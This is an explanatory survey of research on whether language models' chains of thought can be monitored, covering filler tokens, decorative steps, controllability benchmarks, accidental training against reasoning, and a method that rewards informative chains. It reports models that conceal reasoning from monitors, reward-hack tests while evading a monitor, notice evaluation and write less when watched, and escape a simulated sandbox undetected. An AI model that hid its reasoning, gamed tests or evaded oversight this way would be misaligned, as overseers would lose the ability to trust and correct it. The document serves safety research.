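A row of dots is the extreme case of uninformative text. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, and only the last digit of each sum counts. The model learned to solve the task perfectly when it wrote dots before its answer. Its accuracy was low when it had to answer immediately, even after five times as much training.

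The padding dots let the network do more work in parallel. One position can add the first and second items while another adds the first and third, and a later layer can check whether any remaining item completes a sum. But the network learned to use the dots only from training examples that spelled out a parallel method, not from examples in which each step depended on earlier results.

The commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler tokens, but some later models benefit from them. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer fairly easy competition problems without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent right, and 51 percent when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. Using 300 words of mock Latin or five copies of the problem worked just as well. On arithmetic, however, the same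 kind of filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53 to 32 percent, while repeating the problem raised it to 68 percent.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found similar gains in two large open-weight models. The table shows their accuracy in percent without and with filler.

| Example of the task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | not reported |
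| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| A chain of simple equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

They then looked for the missing steps inside the network by converting its activations at each filler dot into the tokens they most resembled. In the task with two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrong, both atomic numbers usually still appeared, but the sum did not.

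The network also used these hidden values. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the internal numbers at 100 dots with those from a different question, the model gave the other question's answer 13 percent of the time. Using a language model to help interpret the results, they recovered 82 to 94 percent of the intermediate values. At least on tasks with such clear-cut steps, someone with access to the network could learn a good deal that a reader can't learn from the dots.

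Filler can hide less reasoning than a looped network or hidden states passed from token to token, because it adds no opaque serial depth. Brauer and colleagues found that with filler, the hidden steps appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote its steps, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it.

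Ordinary words could work the same way as dots, which is a concern for monitoring. A model could write harmless sentences while using their positions for unrelated parallel computation. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, the related model Kimi K2.5 could produce its own filler when shown examples, and writing 25 numbers before its answer raised its accuracy on the equations from 29 to 46 percent.

### Tokens as stored state

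*State over Tokens* offers an explanation of how text can be essential to an answer without describing how the model reached it. The model is like a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses their memory every ten seconds. Before each loss, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. They would write down whatever they needed to continue, perhaps in abbreviations only they understood, and leave out most of the thinking. A stranger who read the board might misunderstand it completely.

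The paper's mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can work out each number from all the earlier ones. To get 42, it computes

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

The program needs the first five numbers to find the sixth, but they don't show the multiplications and additions that produced it. A program could also compute two numbers at a time and write only every second one: 1, 5, 42. Or it could add 10 to everything it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads a number back. All these programs compute the same numbers, but the second record also omits some of the results, and the third misleads anyone who doesn't know about the added 10.

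These examples show what is possible, but not what language models usually do. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models don't rely mainly on private codes. As little as the first 20 percent of a stronger model's reasoning helped weaker models solve problems they had previously failed, even when the models came from different companies. A private code would be unlikely to transfer so easily, although two models could still share associations that people don't.

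Malach's theorem guarantees that the last token will usually be the correct answer. The earlier tokens can be any symbols that a linear rule can generate, so the theorem doesn't show how much people can learn from the text.

The XOR example shows that the theorem doesn't determine what a written bit means. The first written bit was 1 when both inputs were 1, so a reader could take it for a carry. The predictor could instead write the opposite bit, 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The second rule would then output 1 when x₁ + x₂ + 2·z₁ is at least 3, and the answers would be the same. The theorem covers both versions, but a reader who took the reversed bit for a carry would be wrong on every input.

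The theorem also gives no reason to expect a transformer's written reasoning to be complete, because a transformer, unlike a linear predictor, can compute things in its layers that it never writes down.

### Telling necessary steps from decorative ones

Researchers can test whether a model depends on a written step by changing the step. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this twice for each step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. They then averaged the sizes of the two changes to score how much the model depended on the step.

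The second test matters because a chain may contain the same result twice. Altering one copy has no effect if the model can use the other, so the first test alone would make both copies look useless. When the earlier steps are damaged, a correct later step can lead the model back to the right answer, which shows that the step is useful.

On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35 percent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, changed the probability by half a percentage point or less. For Qwen3.6-35B, the figure was nearly 60 percent. The researchers call these steps decorative. Many were calculations, and in some the model appeared to check its own work. Decorative steps were mixed in with steps the model depended on. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps were removed.

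More of a chain tends to be decorative on easy questions than on hard ones. *Reasoning Theater* compared how well the final answer could be predicted by probes reading a model's internal numbers and by a monitor reading its text. On questions that mainly tested recall, the probes could identify the answer almost from the start, long before the monitor could. As DeepSeek-R1 worked through graduate-level science questions, the probes and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the text tracked real changes in the model's internal prediction. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between probes and monitor also shrank on the harder questions, but by less.

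*Reasoning Theater* also found that moments of doubt or sudden insight appeared almost only in responses where the probes recorded a large shift. This link held for whole responses, but results were mixed on whether the shift happened at the same moment as the written insight. The finding is therefore compatible with the decorative self-checks that Zhao, Sun and colleagues found, since a response can contain genuine uncertainty and still include a check that changes nothing.

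In a different test, Bachmann and colleagues cut a chain off at various points, had the model complete it 128 times from each point, and counted how often it reached the correct answer. Some steps, such as noticing that a problem is symmetrical, raised the success rate sharply. Others lowered it by leading the model into an approach that didn't work. In some correct chains the rate stayed near zero until the very end, which usually meant that the model had guessed. This happened in 20 percent of the correct chains from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B and in none of those from Qwen3-32B.

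A step that doesn't raise the success rate may still be necessary. A model that can reliably do a long multiplication will succeed just as often whether its reasoning is cut off before or after the multiplication, because it can write the multiplication again. It might still fail if it had to skip the multiplication. Altering a step and letting the model rewrite it therefore measure different things, and neither test alone shows that the model could have done without the step.

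All these tests require access to the model and many repeated runs. Someone who has only the finished text must read it and judge which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared such judgments with the steps' measured importance. The text indicated reasonably well which steps were consequential when the answer was incorrect, but hardly at all when it was correct.

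## How scale and training change what the text reveals

How much a monitor can learn from a chain of thought depends on how the developer made the model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* explains that training shapes the text to lead to answers that earn a high reward, while a monitor uses the same text to predict the model's behaviour. The monitor can do this only if training happens to preserve the details it needs.

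In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how chain-of-thought monitorability changes from pretraining to the last stages of training. They measured no-CoT capability, or what a model can solve without writing any steps, and CoT controllability, or how well it can shape its reasoning on instruction. Better pretraining and some architecture changes raise no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise controllability. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

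Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability shows how much reasoning a model could leave out of its chain of thought, and controllability shows how much it could alter the reasoning it does write down. A model could score high on both and still write down everything an overseer wants to know.

### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

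perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pretraining minimizes the logarithm of perplexity, and therefore perplexity itself.

Lower perplexity probably brings more hidden reasoning partly because people often write down results without the steps. Suppose the training text contains "147 + 255 = 402". A model that looks only one column ahead for a carry can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4, so it gives each a probability of about 50 percent. A model that works out both carries in its layers gives the 4 nearly 100 percent, which lowers its perplexity. In ordinary pretraining, the model can't write out the carries before it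 predicts the digit, so it can improve only by doing more computation within the forward pass.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post of December 5, compiles evidence that the perplexity of a base model, meaning a model after pretraining alone, is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The post infers that progress on perplexity makes models harder to monitor. It asks all leading companies to publish how their models' no-CoT time horizons vary with perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

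The correlation can't show what causes the improvement, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, deeper and trained on more data. This matters little to an overseer, since developers usually increase size, depth and data together. The inference about monitoring is less certain, because a more capable model also takes on harder tasks and may need to write as much for those as its predecessor did for easier ones. But that doesn't help an overseer detect misbehaviour that is no harder than before. If a plan takes a person ten minutes to devise, a model could hide it once it can do that much reasoning without writing.

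*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, reports that no-CoT time horizons have roughly doubled every year. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in December UK AISI put GPT-6 Astra's horizon in mathematics at about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for the models it had tested before. At one doubling a year, that increase would take nearly three years.

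Pachocki and colleagues' finding about architecture doesn't rule out that Astra's reported loops contributed to this jump. The finding also doesn't contradict OpenAI's earlier statement about architecture, which concerned Astra's control over its chain of thought.

### Instructions about how to think

In March 2026, models' ability to control their chains of thought still looked reassuringly low. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a collection of more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing test in science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lowercase, avoiding certain words relevant to the problem, or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

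The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. Their reasoning often contained a correct description of the task and an acknowledgement that they were failing at it, but they continued to fail. Larger open-weight models did somewhat better than smaller ones, though the advantage levelled off. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning on mathematics both lowered scores. The reinforcement learning cut the score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, by more than a factor of ten.

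Longer chains may fail more often partly because they give a model more chances to slip. If a model follows an instruction in 99 percent of its sentences and one lapse counts as a failure, it will succeed on 37 percent of 100-sentence chains but on fewer than 1 percent of 500-sentence chains. Reinforcement learning often makes chains longer, which could explain some of the drop for OLMo too. Those extra chances also help an overseer, because one slip in a long text may be enough to reveal what a model is doing.

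Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly. OpenAI also used an automated search for prompts that would raise controllability. These prompts worked on the instructions used in the search but helped little with new kinds of instructions, so careless wording alone does not explain the low scores.

The benchmark measures whether models obey harmless instructions, but the real concern is a model with its own reason to conceal something. OpenAI acknowledged that an ideal test would use models that pursue bad goals without being asked, and that the instructions it chose may make controllability look higher or lower than it is. It therefore proposed using the scores as an early warning and promised to publish them for future models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

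The warning came within six months, when GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9 percent. Its predecessor had scored 16.1 percent, close to the best score in March. The comparison with March is only approximate because OpenAI took both newer scores from chains of a certain length.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend in other models. UK AISI found that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggle to keep it out of a text of tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this with explicit instructions and did not estimate how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

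Models can also change what they write because they suspect someone is reading. AISI found that in 96 percent of test runs before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stated in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that even in ordinary use, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says it did not intend.

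Models' actions are also becoming harder to judge, so overseers cannot rely on them to make up for less informative text. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access, while a monitor checked their actions without reading their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs, which the 45 percent figure excludes, so about 16 percent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

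### Reinforcement learning can work in either direction

Reinforcement learning lowered OLMo's controllability score but strengthened Astra's control over its reasoning, so its effect on controllability varies. The two cases differ in model size, training tasks and much else, and Pachocki and colleagues conclude only that reinforcement learning *can* raise controllability.

Earlier work had reported that chains of thought become more informative early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. If this always happened, developers would get more monitorable models without training for monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested several families of models on different kinds of training data and found that the improvement is not universal and depends strongly on the data, particularly their diversity.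 A developer who trains a model on one narrow subject therefore can't assume that its reasoning will become more informative as its answers improve.

### Visible reasoning that a model can shape

The finding about model-generated data complicates Cirstea's proposal to train models on reasoning written by larger ones. If such data also increase controllability, the method that makes the reasoning visible also gives the model more control over what the visible reasoning contains.

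One plausible mechanism is that models get practice in writing reasoning to meet a requirement the text doesn't mention, because much synthetic reasoning is written this way. Zelikman and colleagues, for example, trained their model partly on its own arguments for answers they had supplied. This is a conjecture, but developers could test it by comparing such data with successful attempts that the model made without help.

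The evidence gives developers enough reason to measure controllability before and after training on synthetic reasoning, but it is too weak to make a case against the proposal. It comes from one company's study. Model-generated data can include far more than worked solutions, so the result may not apply equally to the step-by-step traces Cirstea had in mind. A model that can write in lowercase on request also hasn't necessarily learned to conceal a plan.

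A weak forward pass would also limit the damage from controllability, because the model would still have to write down its intermediate results, however well it controlled the wording. The exception is short influences, such as a user's preference, which even a shallow model could learn to leave out. Controllability is more worrying in a model that is also highly capable without CoT, because that model needs to write less and has more control over how it writes it.

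### When training grades the reasoning

Developers might want to penalize misbehaviour that they see in a chain of thought. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

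Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overstated the improvement. The penalty also removed evidence that developers could have used to find the remaining shortcuts. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It has separately acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, but the accident doesn't establish why.

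Such accidents have happened at other companies. Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 percent of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which counts this as at least the company's second independent incident. Redwood Research mainly criticizes the company's processes. It expects worse failures once AI systems do more of the work and people check less of it, if developers can't reliably carry out a simple plan such as keeping the reasoning away from the grader.

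OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its Instant and mini models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this pressure would damage monitorability. Google's result may differ because the pressure differed in strength and target. Google penalised mentions of the behaviour that an overseer would want to find.

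Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully remove the training pressure on it. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues (2025) trained models with penalties that depended only on the final output, and the chains of thought still became less informative. They identify two causes. First, the same network writes the reasoning and the output, so training it to produce harmless-looking output can also make its reasoning look harmless. Second, the output depends on the reasoning before it, so if harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking output, reinforcement learning will make that reasoning more common, even though nobody graded it.

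Developers can counter these causes by using separate networks for the reasoning and the output, or by applying the output penalty only to output tokens. Drori and colleagues found that these changes gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. OpenAI's policy of not grading the chain of thought avoids the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but a model may still learn to leave things out of its reasoning when its answers are trained.

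Pressure on the text isn't always harmful. Another group of researchers proposed that its effect depends on how the reward for the reasoning relates to the reward for the output. If the text that scores well also helps the model reach a correct answer, training reinforces useful, transparent reasoning. The pressure does harm when the model needs a kind of reasoning to earn the output reward but loses the reasoning reward by writing it down. The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks, one of which was to keep track of a series of coin flips. Their classification of the pairs predicted how monitorable the models became.

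### Rewarding text that predicts the answer

If training can make a chain of thought less informative, it should also be able to make it more informative. Earlier attempts rewarded a model whenever a monitor read its reasoning correctly, but the gains were small and inconsistent. This method also requires developers to know in advance what the monitor should look for. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Anwar, Bakker and two colleagues, proposes an extra training stage that uses no monitor and no examples of misbehaviour.

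The method rewards mutual information between the chain of thought and the output. This is the amount by which reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. To estimate it, the researchers have the model answer each prompt x several times, which gives n pairs of a chain z and an output o. They then calculate how probable each output would have been after each of the n chains. The reward for a pair is

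r = (1/|o|) × log[ p(o | x, z) / (average of p(o | x, z′) over all n chains z′) ],

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens. A chain earns a high reward if its own output is much more likely after it than after the other chains.

Suppose the output is a single token and there are four chains. The output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after every chain, the reward would be 0, because a reader couldn't tell from the chain which output would follow.

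Two further parts of the method are meant to keep the model from raising this reward in bad ways. Training concentrates on the least informative 75 percent of chains and gives no extra reward for improving the best ones, so a high average can't hide uninformative chains. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. Without this penalty, the model could invent a private code in which, say, a certain greeting signals a certain answer, so that the chain predicts the output perfectly but gives a human reader no information.

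The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 200 steps to write shorter chains, then applied the method. A language model graded each chain from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the necessary reasoning and whether an unaided person could understand it.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of the token savings kept |
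|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The method recovered part of the lost information while giving up only about a fifth to a quarter of the savings. It worked best on science questions, the subject of the training. The paper says that overall the method recovered most or all of the lost monitorability, which is generous given these figures. The losses were small to begin with, at most a third of a point on the four-point scale. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved.

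The second, harder test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers had trained it to write programs that passed the tests it could see while keeping its reasoning from alerting a monitor. Many of these programs failed hidden tests, which shows that they didn't solve the problem. The table gives the results for a monitor that read only the chain of thought.

| Model | Cheating programs the monitor flagged | Other programs it wrongly flagged |
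|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After rewarding informative chains, without the limit on private codes | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After the full method | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the limit, the monitor caught more of the cheating but raised many more false alarms, and fewer of the programs worked. If cheating and honest programs were equally common, 91 percent of the monitor's alarms would be correct after the full method, compared with 73 percent without the limit. Longer text accounts for little of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded only length until the chains were about as long, the monitor caught just 3.9 percent of the cheating. Even after the full method, the monitor missed more than 60 percent of the cheating.

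The third model, which had become less monitorable after fine-tuning on synthetic documents, also improved. This case is relevant to the suspicion that Astra learned about monitoring from descriptions in its pretraining data. The method also helped models that the researchers hadn't made less monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports, in a summary of the work, that monitors reading the chain of thought and probes reading the network's internal numbers became better at predicting unsafe responses. The models' answers also came to depend more on what they had written.

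A model's score can rise because it has become more open about the same behaviour, or because it has switched to a different way of reasoning that leads to different behaviour. The researchers call these outcomes revelation and replacement, and their method favours neither. Replacement could be welcome if a cheating model starts to solve problems honestly, but a developer would then learn less about what the original model had been doing.

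The formula also gives a model no reward for mentioning that it cheats if it cheats in the same way every time, because it rewards a chain for distinguishing its output from the model's other outputs to the same prompt. The method should therefore work best on behaviour that varies between attempts, and developers might need other methods for misbehaviour that a model repeats every time.

No training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write text that only looks informative. Leaving the monitor out of training makes this less likely, because the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor catches. The researchers found no meaningful change in CoT controllability for the shortened GPT-OSS-120B after accounting for chain length. They have not shown that the same would hold for a model like Astra, which starts with far more control over its reasoning.
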